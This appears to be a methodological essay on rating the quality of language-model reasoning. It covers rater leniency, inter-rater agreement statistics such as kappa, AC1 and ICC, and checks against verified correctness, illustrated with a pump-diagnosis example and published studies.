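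Some raters are stricter than others. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares advice on medicines from physicians and from ChatGPT. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Differences in knowledge probably explain part of this, though the beginner reported more errors than the advanced evaluator. All three found far fewer errors in the physicians' answers, but their strictness affected the size of the difference, which was 40 percentage points for the beginner, 26 for the advanced evaluator and 39 for the expert.

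Severity creates a false gain when strict and lenient raters score different mixtures of outputs. Suppose that a lenient engineer gives reports an average of 4.2 and a strict one gives equally good reports 3.2. The lenient engineer happens to score 15 of the 20 chain-of-thought reports and only 5 of the 20 standard ones:

- Chain-of-thought: 0.75 × 4.2 + 0.25 × 3.2 = 3.95
- Standard: 0.25 × 4.2 + 0.75 × 3.2 = 3.45

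The result is a gain of 14% between two sets of equally good reports. It disappears if each engineer scores the same number of reports from each prompt. When that is impractical, researchers can include a term for each rater in the statistical model:

score = overall average + effect of the prompt + leniency of the rater + ease of the task + remaining variation.

The model then estimates the prompt's effect by comparing scores from the same rater. Guo and colleagues used this kind of model for their main result.

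A single term per rater is not enough when a rater is generous to only one kind of output. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, asked three radiologists to score how clinically plausible four models' reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 5. The median scores were:

| Model | Junior (1 year's experience) | Mid-level (5 years) | Senior (10 years) |
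|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT-o3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The junior radiologist gave two of the models the same median score as the other radiologists did, and so was not lenient in general. But Grok-3's lead over ChatGPT-o3 was 2.0 points in the junior radiologist's ratings, 0.5 in the mid-level radiologist's and 1.0 in the senior radiologist's. A study with only one of these raters could have reported a difference of 67%, 17% or 33%, depending on the rater.

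Grok-3's reasoning was also by far the longest. When the models worked from descriptions of the scans, its median length was 3,376 words, compared with 144 to 336 for the others. The junior radiologist may have taken the length as a sign of care, or the more experienced ones may have found it tiresome. With only one radiologist at each level, Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience on the ratings from that of personal taste.

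Researchers can let the prompt's effect vary between raters by adding a term to the statistical model. Three raters are too few to estimate that variation well, so reporting each rater's gain separately is more informative. If two engineers find a gain of 0.1 points and a third finds 1.0, readers should know that the average gain of 0.4 comes mostly from the third.

### Training raters and testing them

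Hosking and colleagues suggest using precise instructions, several examples and trained raters to reduce halo effects. Training works best when the examples separate qualities that usually go together. For the pump, the engineers could practise on a short report that is right, a long one that is wrong, and a hesitant one whose doubts are justified. Each engineer should score a report alone before the group discusses it. The discussion should refer to the criteria, or the group may adopt the preferences of its most senior member.

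**Scoring one criterion at a time** makes a rater's first impression less likely to affect every score. An engineer could score all the reports for technical accuracy, then score them for logical structure in a new order. They may still remember the earlier scores, so using different raters for each criterion is safer, though more expensive. Separate questions on one form may not be enough. When Wu and Aji used them, crowdworkers still rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 and 963 points). GPT-4 did better with separate criteria, but it judged each one in a separate query.

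Researchers can also use **planted errors** to test whether raters read both kinds of output equally carefully. They add the same kinds of error to some reports from each prompt, mix these with the ordinary reports, and leave them out of the final averages. Suppose the engineers catch 80% of the planted errors in standard reports but only 50% in chain-of-thought reports. If 30% of the ordinary reports under each prompt contain an error, and the engineers catch these at the same rates, they will find errors in 24% of the standard reports and 15% of the chain-of-thought reports. The new prompt will seem more accurate only because its reports are harder to check.

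The planted errors have to resemble those that models make. One of the major errors Wu and Aji planted was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, which a non-expert could catch. A better test for engineers is an invented reading, or a cause that the report rejects for a plausible but false reason. Both prompts need enough planted errors for a fair comparison. With five in each set, catching one more changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

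## Measuring whether the raters agree

Planted errors show whether each engineer reads carefully, but two careful engineers can still score the same report differently. If they often do, the size of a gain depends partly on who was on the panel. To measure this, researchers have several raters score the same outputs independently and calculate their inter-rater agreement. They should use the scores raters gave before discussing them, because discussion makes raters more likely to agree.

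### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two engineers each mark the same 100 pump reports as pass or fail and agree on 86. Their percent agreement is 86%. That figure includes matches by chance, since two engineers who tossed coins would agree on about 50 reports.

Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

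Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each engineer had given the same number of passes and fails as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose both engineers passed 43 of the reports and both failed another 43. They split on the other 14, with each engineer passing seven that the other failed. Each has then passed 50 reports and failed 50:

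p_e = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50

κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72

Some well-known studies report only percentage agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which surveys agreement reporting in AI evaluation, cites one in which 40 contractors ranked model outputs and agreed 72% to 77% of the time. If those figures refer to choices between two outputs, chance would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.44 to 0.54. The survey's best example of good practice is an audit of 812 test tasks for web-browsing agents, which reports a kappa of 0.83 with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.85.

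Verbal labels for these values are only conventions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among agreement statistics, treats agreement as a context-dependent indicator, not an absolute measure of quality. A kappa of 0.6 might be enough to compare two prompts over hundreds of reports, but it would be worrying if one engineer's verdict decided whether to shut down a pump.

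### When nearly every report passes

Now suppose that the model has improved and most reports are good. The engineers again disagree on 14 reports, split evenly, but this time both pass 85 and both fail only one. Each has passed 92 reports, so chance agreement is much higher:

p_e = 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853

κ = (0.860 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.05

| | Passes and fails balanced | Nearly all pass |
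|---|---|---|
| Both engineers pass | 43 | 85 |
| Both engineers fail | 43 | 1 |
| Only one engineer passes | 7 + 7 | 7 + 7 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, but the 0.05 is still informative. Of the 15 reports in the second set that at least one engineer failed, the engineers agreed on failing only one. They agree that most reports are fine, but they rarely agree on which ones are bad. That would be a serious weakness in a study meant to catch faulty diagnoses, and a smaller one in a study that only has to show that most reports pass.

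Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of luck. For two categories, it is

p_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of passes. With π = 0.92, p_e is 0.147 and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) = 0.84. The statistic in effect treats lopsided verdicts as a sign that the cases were easy, whereas kappa treats them as something that careless raters could have produced by passing almost everything.

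Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, chose AC1 because most of the medical students' case summaries were factually correct. They warn that AC1 tends to be higher than kappa, so readers should not apply the same labels to both, and they also publish weighted kappas. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures for a similar reason. Publishing the four counts in the table is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

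### Scores on a scale

Cohen's kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to the distance between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it counts in proportion to the square of that distance, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

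The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Suppose the engineers score 100 reports and use only 3, 4 and 5. Both give a score of 3 to the same 20 reports, 4 to another 32 and 5 to another 20. They differ by one point on the remaining 28, split evenly among the four possible combinations (3 and 4, 4 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 4). Kappa is then 0.56 without weights, 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used to interpret "a kappa of 0.74".

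In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of simulated counselling, two raters gave exactly the same rating 74.2% of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.675. About four-fifths of their ratings were 4s and 5s, so a fair number of the exact matches would have occurred by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the scores. Its advantage is that it allows any number of raters, works for labels or scores, and can handle missing ratings, so it suits a panel of five engineers in which each report goes to whichever three are free. But it has the same prevalence problem as kappa, and its values for the two sets of pass-or-fail reports are also 0.72 and 0.05.

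The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits studies that average numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_raters + V_rest)

Each V is a variance. V_raters measures how much raters differ in overall leniency, and V_rest covers everything else, including one engineer's dislike of a particular report. If the three values for the pump reports are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the ICC is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.50.

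That version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency by leaving out V_raters, which gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63. The consistency version is a fair choice when every engineer scores every report. Otherwise, differences in leniency between engineers can create a false gain, so researchers need the absolute version.

A correlation between two raters' scores cannot show whether one rater is more lenient than the other. In *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026) had four experts score 100 chains of mathematical reasoning from 1 to 5. They compared the experts with one another and with a model that scored the same chains, using Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores. The model's correlations with the experts were respectable, ranging from 0.65 to 0.83, but even an expert who always gave one point less than a colleague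 would have a correlation of 1 with that colleague.

### One rater or the average of several

Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual errors, so a panel's mean score is more reliable than one engineer's score. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.50 and three engineers, R = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The 0.75 is the reliability of the panel's average rating, and the 0.50 is the reliability of one engineer's rating. A study that reports averages may use the higher figure if it says that the figure applies to the average, but a waterworks that plans to have one engineer check each report should use the lower one.

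The same ratings can look middling or excellent depending on the statistic. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored 449 days of model behaviour for how far the model had recognised a user's delusions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, the single-rater ICC 0.82 and the averaged ICC 0.95. None of these figures shows that one rater was stricter or more lenient than the rest. That rater's weighted kappa with the others was about 0.69, while the other three agreed with one another at 0.91 to 0.95.

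The contrast is starker in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On four of the five scales, the single-rater ICC was only 0.20 to 0.26, while the averaged ICC was 0.79 to 0.84. Eight to ten experts rated each session, and for that many raters the formula gives an averaged ICC of only about 0.67 to 0.78. Reaching the published averages would take about 15 raters. According to the paper, these averages do not directly estimate the reliability of the sessions' mean scores, because different experts rated different sessions.

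Stadler and colleagues used a language model as the rater, running Mistral 7B, a small model, five times on the same summaries. With the plainest prompt, the ICC for the average of the five runs was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32. The ICC for a single run would be about 0.59. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because Fleiss' kappa counts near misses as full disagreements.

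| Statistic | Design it suits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any design, next to another statistic | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels such as pass or fail | Drops when nearly all outputs get the same label |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, unordered labels | The same, and no credit for near misses |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | Depends on the weights |
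| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing scores | Drops when outputs hardly differ |
| Gwet's AC1 (AC2 for ordered scores) | Lopsided labels | Can hide disagreement about the rare bad outputs |
| ICC | Numerical scores that the study will average | Has single-rater, averaged, absolute and consistency versions |

Researchers should report agreement for each criterion, with a confidence interval, whichever statistic they choose. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts coded 60 emotionally supportive replies for three qualities. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. The interval for endorsement ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the experts' true agreement on it could have been anywhere from negligible to quite good.

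### Agreement within each condition

When a study of prompts combines two sets of outputs, raters can show agreement beyond chance overall but not within either set. Suppose two engineers mark the same 100 chain-of-thought reports and 100 baseline reports as pass or fail. Both recognise and like the chain-of-thought layout, so each passes 90% of those reports and 10% of the baseline reports, but otherwise chooses at random.

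The engineers agree on 82 of the 100 reports in each condition. For the chain-of-thought reports, both pass 81 and both fail one. For the baseline reports, both pass one and both fail 81. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0 in both conditions.

When the researchers pool all 200 reports, the engineers still agree on 82%. But each has now passed half of the reports, which lowers chance agreement to 0.50:

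κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

That figure reflects only that the engineers favour the same prompt, though many readers would call it good agreement. The prompt's reports may really be better as a group, or both engineers may be reacting to the headings. Either way, they have not shown that they can tell a good report from a bad one produced by the same prompt. A pooled figure, such as the kappa above 0.80 that Zhou and colleagues report in their study of network attacks, should therefore be accompanied by separate agreement figures for each condition.

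Separate alpha figures can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating agreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, alpha for individual models ranged from 0.84 down to slightly negative values. The negative values came from four models that never got past the first stage of recognition. Raters agreed more about these models than about any others, but the scores varied so little that one stray rating could outweigh everything else. Percent agreement within each condition and the average difference between raters in points both show the agreement that alpha misses.

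### How well raters agree about reasoning

Raters may also find one kind of reasoning harder to judge than another. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label the style, not the quality, of 68 chains of reasoning as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Half the chains came from a reasoning model and half from a related model with chain-of-thought prompting. Kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the prompted model.

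One chain shows how the two annotators came to disagree. The question was whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. In formal logic it does, and the model mentioned this rule, but it also wrote that burning plastic at home is harmful, and it answered no. One annotator labelled the chain "everyday" and the other labelled it "mixed".

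The annotators also noted whether each chain contained explicit logical terms, everyday interpretation or expressions of doubt. Ozeki and colleagues used fixed rules to rebuild the labels from these simpler observations. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model's chains but only to 0.19 for the other model's. The researchers conclude that the annotators of the reasoning model's chains had seen the same signals but combined them differently, whereas the other model's chains were ambiguous.

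The result supports asking raters for observations instead of one overall label, though the researchers tested the revised scheme on the same chains that had revealed the problem. The difference in rater agreement between the models is also uncertain, because there were only 34 chains per model. It still matters when comparing prompts, since raters who agree reasonably well about one condition could agree at close to chance level about the other.

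Experts can agree much more closely when the task is well defined. In *BrainTRACE*, Lan, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked two neuroradiologists to score model answers about ten patients with brain tumours, each followed over several scans. Every case had six steps, from locating the abnormality to an overall conclusion. The radiologists worked independently, scored each answer from 1 to 5 and flagged critical errors. Their weighted kappa was 0.82 for the scores, and their kappa was 0.77 for the error flags.

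Agreement varied a great deal by step:

| Step | Weighted kappa between the radiologists |
|---|---|
| Locating the main abnormality | 0.86 |
| Early change between scans | 0.79 |
| Describing that change | 0.94 |
| Course of the disease over time | 0.75 |
| Latest status | 0.65 |
| Overall conclusion | 0.31 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater ambiguity of an answer that has to bring all the evidence together. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for rating studies, which mostly ask experts to judge whole analyses. But kappa may also have fallen because the models they tested almost never produced an acceptable overall conclusion. If most of the ten scores for that step were low, kappa would be lower even if the radiologists seldom differed by much. Ten answers per step are too few to tell which explanation is right.

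The six values average 0.72, below the overall 0.82. Pooling could also explain this difference, since the radiologists would agree that early steps were generally better than the conclusions. One radiologist also rescored all the answers after the team finalised the criteria, and the published figures use the new scores. The figures therefore indicate how well experts can agree once the criteria are settled, and experts who see a scoring form for the first time may agree less.

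### Agreement is not validity

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If three engineers all prefer long reports, a bias that blinding leaves in place, that preference will raise both their agreement and the measured gain. Averaging their scores does not remove the bias, because it cancels only the errors that differ between them.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) used a panel of four language models to judge which written rules an automatic checker could verify. The models often disagreed on regulatory text, with pairwise kappas of 0.20 to 0.50. They agreed more on rules for AI agents, but partly because they shared a tendency to overestimate what the checker could verify. When all four judged one of those rules verifiable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% on other material.

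The same paper draws a parallel with psychiatry, where psychiatrists wrote explicit decision rules for diagnoses because clinicians had disagreed so much. Even so, in field trials of the DSM-5 diagnostic manual, kappa was below 0.40 for nine diagnoses. Critics also argue that greater reliability did not bring greater validity. Tightening a rating form can likewise raise agreement without making the ratings more valid. If a rule awards full marks for completeness to any pump report that names three possible causes, engineers will agree almost perfectly by counting causes, however weak the report's reasons are.

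### Disagreement worth keeping

Experts sometimes disagree because they value different things, and that difference can be a study's most useful result. Researchers usually treat low agreement as a measurement fault and respond by retraining the raters or averaging their scores, but averaging can hide the difference.

*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared two plain-language versions of each of 64 medical reports from a clinic for older people at risk of falling, one written by a model and the other by one of two physicians. Two blinded experts rated each version on clarity, completeness, correctness and language, for a total score of 4 to 20 points.

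| Rater | Physicians' versions | Model's versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (sports scientist) | 16.8 | 17.9 | +1.1 |
| Expert 2 (geriatrician) | 14.5 | 13.9 | −0.6 |
| Average of the two | 15.6 | 15.9 | +0.3 |

The sports scientist clearly preferred the model's versions. The geriatrician leaned towards the physicians' versions, though chance could explain that difference (P = 0.15). The gap of 1.7 points between the two experts' verdicts is harder to attribute to chance. An average gain of 0.3 points, or about 2%, would make the versions look nearly equal, but neither expert quite held that view.

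Both experts found the physicians' versions more complete. These were also much longer, at about 2,500 characters compared with 1,500, and the physicians had no length limit. So the experts agreed about what the model had left out but may have disagreed about how much it mattered to a patient. With only one expert from each profession, we cannot tell whether their disagreement reflects their training or individual differences. The 64 older people who rated the texts preferred the model's versions, so it also matters whose judgement the study is meant to represent.

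*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) offers stronger evidence of principled disagreement. In it, three psychiatrists rated language models' replies about mental health. The overall single-rater ICC was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the reliability to only about 0.52. Alpha was negative on four of the qualities they rated, because when one psychiatrist scored high, the others tended to score low. They disagreed most on the replies with the highest stakes. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks rather than carelessness.

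Suppose a pump report recommends running the pump until the weekend and then opening the strainer. Two production engineers give it 5 because the town keeps its water supply. Two maintenance engineers give it 2 because bubbles will keep damaging the impeller. The average is 3.5, which nobody gave and which would help neither group decide whether to use the model.

Treating a disagreement this way would be a mistake when one rater has overlooked an error, as in most disagreements between the proof judges, because keeping both verdicts would preserve the oversight. *Not Self-Decidable* borrows three terms from research on human judgement that help to separate the cases. Level noise is a difference in overall severity between raters. Pattern noise is a rater's individual reaction to particular cases. Occasion noise is a rater's disagreement with their own earlier score.

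Researchers can measure occasion noise by asking each engineer to rescore ten reports a few weeks later. If an engineer's new scores differ from the old ones as much as from a colleague's, the disagreement between the two engineers is probably not based on principle. If each engineer is consistent but the two still differ, the next step is to show them each other's reasons and ask whether they would change their scores. An engineer who missed an invented reading will usually change the score, but one who thinks the impeller matters more than a weekend's supply will not. Researchers should still use the original scores in the agreement statistics and report the revised ones separately.

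When a difference between groups of raters persists, the paper should report the gain for each group and include a few of the outputs on which the groups disagreed. This is less convenient than a single percentage, and someone choosing a prompt still has to decide which group's ratings to follow. Researchers can make that decision easier by stating beforehand who will use the analyses and recruiting raters from among those users.

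### Repeating the whole evaluation

An agreement statistic indirectly estimates whether a new panel would reach the same result, while recruiting a new panel tests this directly. The ReproHum project organises such repeats for research on language technology, where teams have taken part in yearly shared exercises on reproducing evaluations since 2021 (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*).

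Many evaluations could not be repeated at all. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, cites two 2023 papers in which Belz and colleagues describe this problem. The obstacles named in their titles include unresponsive authors, experimental flaws and "non-repeatable experiments".

Teams have repeated some evaluations with the original researchers' help. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a study of fact-checking explanations, following instructions from the organisers and the original authors. New raters ranked three explanations for each of 40 inputs by how well they covered the important points. The results varied slightly, but the main conclusions held. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeat evaluation of software that detects missing or added content in translations. The original evaluation covered translation from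 English into Chinese and German, but the new team could find skilled annotators only for German.

A second panel of pump engineers or fertility specialists will often be just as hard to find. The first team can at least make it possible to repeat the rating by publishing the rating form, the instructions, all the outputs and each rater's scores. A second panel may also agree with the first about which prompt is better but not about how much better it is. If the first panel's scores rise from 3.0 to 3.6 and the second's from 3.0 to 3.2, both favor the same prompt, but the first has found a gain of 20% and the second a gain of 7%.

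## Checking ratings against verified correctness

A second panel may find the same gain as the first because both like the same things about the text. To learn whether higher ratings mean better reasoning, researchers need some tasks with verified answers. For the pump, these could be past faults whose cause the crew recorded when they opened the machine. Unpublished cases are best, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

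The engineers rate these reports along with the rest, without knowing which faults have a recorded cause. Someone else then marks each diagnosis right or wrong against the crew's record. This gives two gains for the same outputs, one in ratings and one in accuracy. If the ratings came from maintenance reports and the accuracy from a multiple-choice test, the two gains might differ only because the tasks were different.

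### When ratings rise and accuracy does not

Suppose the model diagnoses the same 100 past faults under each prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the engineers rate every report either 4 or 2 for overall quality.

| | Standard, rated 4 | Standard, rated 2 | Chain-of-thought, rated 4 | Chain-of-thought, rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 30 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

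Under both prompts, 60 of the 100 diagnoses are right. The mean rating still rises from 2.8 to 3.5:

(3.5 − 2.8) / 2.8 = 0.25, or a gain of 25%.

With the new prompt, 15 more of the correct diagnoses get a 4, which adds 0.3 points to the mean rating. But 20 more of the incorrect diagnoses also get a 4, which adds 0.4 points. More than half of the gain therefore comes from reports that name the wrong fault.

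The ratings are also less useful under chain-of-thought prompting. A manager who acted only on reports rated 4 would have been right 75% of the time under standard prompting (30 of 40). Under chain-of-thought prompting, the manager would have been right 60% of the time (45 of 75), which is no better than acting on every report.

Some of the gain may still be deserved. The 15 right diagnoses that moved up may have better explanations. A wrong diagnosis can also rest on good reasoning, if every reading pointed to the strainer and no reading could have revealed the real cause. Researchers should have someone reread the 30 highly rated wrong reports and look for a false step. If most of the reports contain one, the engineers were probably responding to the presentation.

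A finding that accuracy stayed flat also needs a margin of uncertainty. If ten diagnoses changed from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, the true change could be about 9 percentage points in either direction. In the study of mouth lesions, chance could explain the rise in accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that accuracy improved or that it stayed the same.

### The expert-persona claim

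An early claim about prompting shows how far judged quality and measured accuracy can differ. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had a model describe an ideal specialist for each question, such as a physicist for a question about atoms, and then told it to answer as that person. They wrote that this could "drastically" improve the quality of answers.

GPT-4, a language model, judged that quality, with no human experts involved. Xu and colleagues sampled 500 of 52,000 instructions and gave GPT-4 two answers to each, both written by GPT-3.5, in random order. GPT-4 chose the persona answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary one 23% of the time. Across the full set, the persona answers were 28% longer on average (138 words compared with 108). Xu and colleagues took the length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but GPT-4 may also have favoured longer answers regardless of quality.

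A year later, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, measured accuracy instead. They gave six models 750 tasks with known answers, hand-picked because published test sets contained so many faulty questions. Expert personas raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which chance could explain (p = 0.21). The average gain from adding "Let's think step by step" was 0%. With that request, GPT-4o's average reply grew from 531 to 931 characters, while its accuracy changed by 0.01%. A panel that rewarded detail could easily have scored those longer replies higher.

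The replication does not prove GPT-4's preferences wrong, because the persona answers may have been clearer or more helpful. It also used short-answer questions, newer models and its own personas, whereas many of the original instructions were open-ended. The 0% result does not show that reasoning is useless, since the models could also reason under the ordinary prompt. But there was no evidence for taking "higher quality" to mean "more often correct".

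*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) also found that telling a model it was a world-class expert did not reliably improve its accuracy on hard academic questions. According to Wharton's summary of the work, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, personas mainly change tone and framing. Search Engine Journal describes experiments in which the models most optimised to follow instructions gained the most in tone and safety from personas, but lost the most factual accuracy. A rating that combined tone, safety and accuracy could therefore rise even as accuracy fell.

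Readers also need to check how a paper defines "accuracy". In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), accuracy is one of six qualities that a language model scores. The score is the model's judgment of whether an answer is right, so it needs checking as much as a clarity score does.

### Polished proofs with false arguments

Proofs make it easier to see how a grader mistakes polish for correctness. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three language models wrote for competition problems. Human experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7, and the researchers then tested how well language models could reproduce those scores.

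The researchers ran two versions of OpenAI's o3 as a grader. One received a correct solution and a marking scheme with each proof, and the other received only general instructions. The version with only general instructions gave the higher score in more than 60% of cases. The researchers then read the 20 proofs on which the two versions disagreed most, by at least 4 points. Of these, 80% were presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental logical error. One such proof got 7 points from the version with only general instructions. The other version gave it 1 because it detected that a key inequality fails for some numbers.

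The grader that gave these proofs too much credit was a language model working without a reference solution. Ma and colleagues compared it with the same model given a reference solution, so the 80% does not measure how often human experts make this mistake. They also compared both versions with human scores on a larger set of proofs. The model scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average without the reference solution and was almost exactly right on average with it, though even then it was off by about a point on a typical proof.

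Without help, the grader scored weak proofs 1.7 points higher and strong proofs 0.8 points lower, on average, than it did with help. At those averages, a proof worth 1 point would get 2.7 and a proof worth 6 would get 5.2, halving the real difference between them. A grader like this can understate a real improvement in the arguments and still reward better writing.

It also did worse on problems that o3 could not solve well itself, where its scores were 1.4 points too high. Human raters may have the same weakness. An engineer who doesn't know why the pump is rattling can judge the report by little except how it reads. Ma and colleagues did not test this on people, but researchers running a rating study could, by giving only half of the engineers the crew's findings before they all score technical accuracy. If the new prompt gains 0.5 points from the engineers without the findings and 0.1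 from those with them, most of the gain came from claims that sounded right but were wrong.

Ma and colleagues told their experts to credit proofs that took another route, because a marking scheme can miss valid alternatives. Engineers who see the crew's findings would need the same instruction, since a report may identify the blocked strainer through a check the crew never made.

### Checking the steps

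Final-answer accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether the reasoning steps are correct. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of problems based on theoretical physics research, warns that a matching number does not by itself make the derivation valid. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe the opposite case, in which GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

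This is one reason why Nwadike and colleagues, in their 2026 guide, prefer mechanical checks of the steps. A program can redo arithmetic, check a solution against the stated constraints, verify a formal proof or rerun the commands that a model reports. They point out that a single false step can do harm when people use the reasoning for teaching or debugging, even if the final answer is right. Judging steps by their plausibility is a poor defence against this, because the most harmful false steps are plausible.

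For the pump, a program could compare every reading in a report with the waterworks' log. It would have caught the invented strainer cleaning in the faulty analysis if the crew logs its maintenance. It could also use the water temperature and the pump maker's minimum to check whether the inlet pressure was low enough for cavitation.

Nwadike and colleagues propose two ways to summarise such checks:

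- The **step validity rate** is the share of valid steps in each analysis, averaged over all analyses.
- The **verified solution rate** is the share of analyses in which every step is valid.

If one pump analysis has four valid steps out of six and another has three out of three, the step validity rate is (0.67 + 1) / 2 = 0.83, and the verified solution rate is 0.50. Adding valid but unnecessary steps can raise the step validity rate without raising the verified solution rate.

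The second rate, however, is lower for longer analyses even when each step is equally reliable. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being valid, all the steps will be valid in 86% of three-step analyses but only 60% of ten-step ones. Chain-of-thought prompting could then appear to make reasoning worse simply because it makes analyses longer. Researchers should report both rates, along with the average number of steps.

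The guide also ranks claims about reasoning by their evidence. At the lowest level, researchers report only whether final answers were right. At the next, they publish the steps without testing them, and at the highest they test whether the steps are valid. But researchers can also reach the highest level by having a language model apply a written rubric where no mechanical check exists, so a reader who sees "verified steps" still has to find out who or what verified them. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that even valid steps may not show how a model reached its answer, so a high rating is evidence about the text and not necessarily about the model's reasoning.

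A program can check very little in many professional analyses. No script can determine whether a waterworks should repair or replace a pump, or whether a lawyer should settle a case. Using only tasks that a program can check would also skew a study towards mathematics and logic, where chain-of-thought prompting helps most.

Researchers can usually check part of an analysis. In a report on whether to replace a pump, a program can check the repair costs and the energy bill, and engineers can judge whether another ten years of service is realistic. A paper should report these results separately. If a new prompt improves the engineers' ratings but leads to more errors in the costs, an average of the two would hide the problem. If ratings agree with accuracy on the parts that can be checked, there is some reason to trust the ratings of the rest, but less when the rest requires a different kind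 of judgement.

### When the expert is wrong

Experts can also reject reasoning that is right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The team at first thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In each case, the system's answer proved right once the specialist had corrected the solution.

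The team graded final numerical answers automatically, and nobody rated the reasoning. The finding is still a warning for rating studies, because these specialists had chosen the problems and worked out the solutions themselves. An expert who spends ten minutes reading someone else's analysis is less likely to notice that a surprising step is correct.

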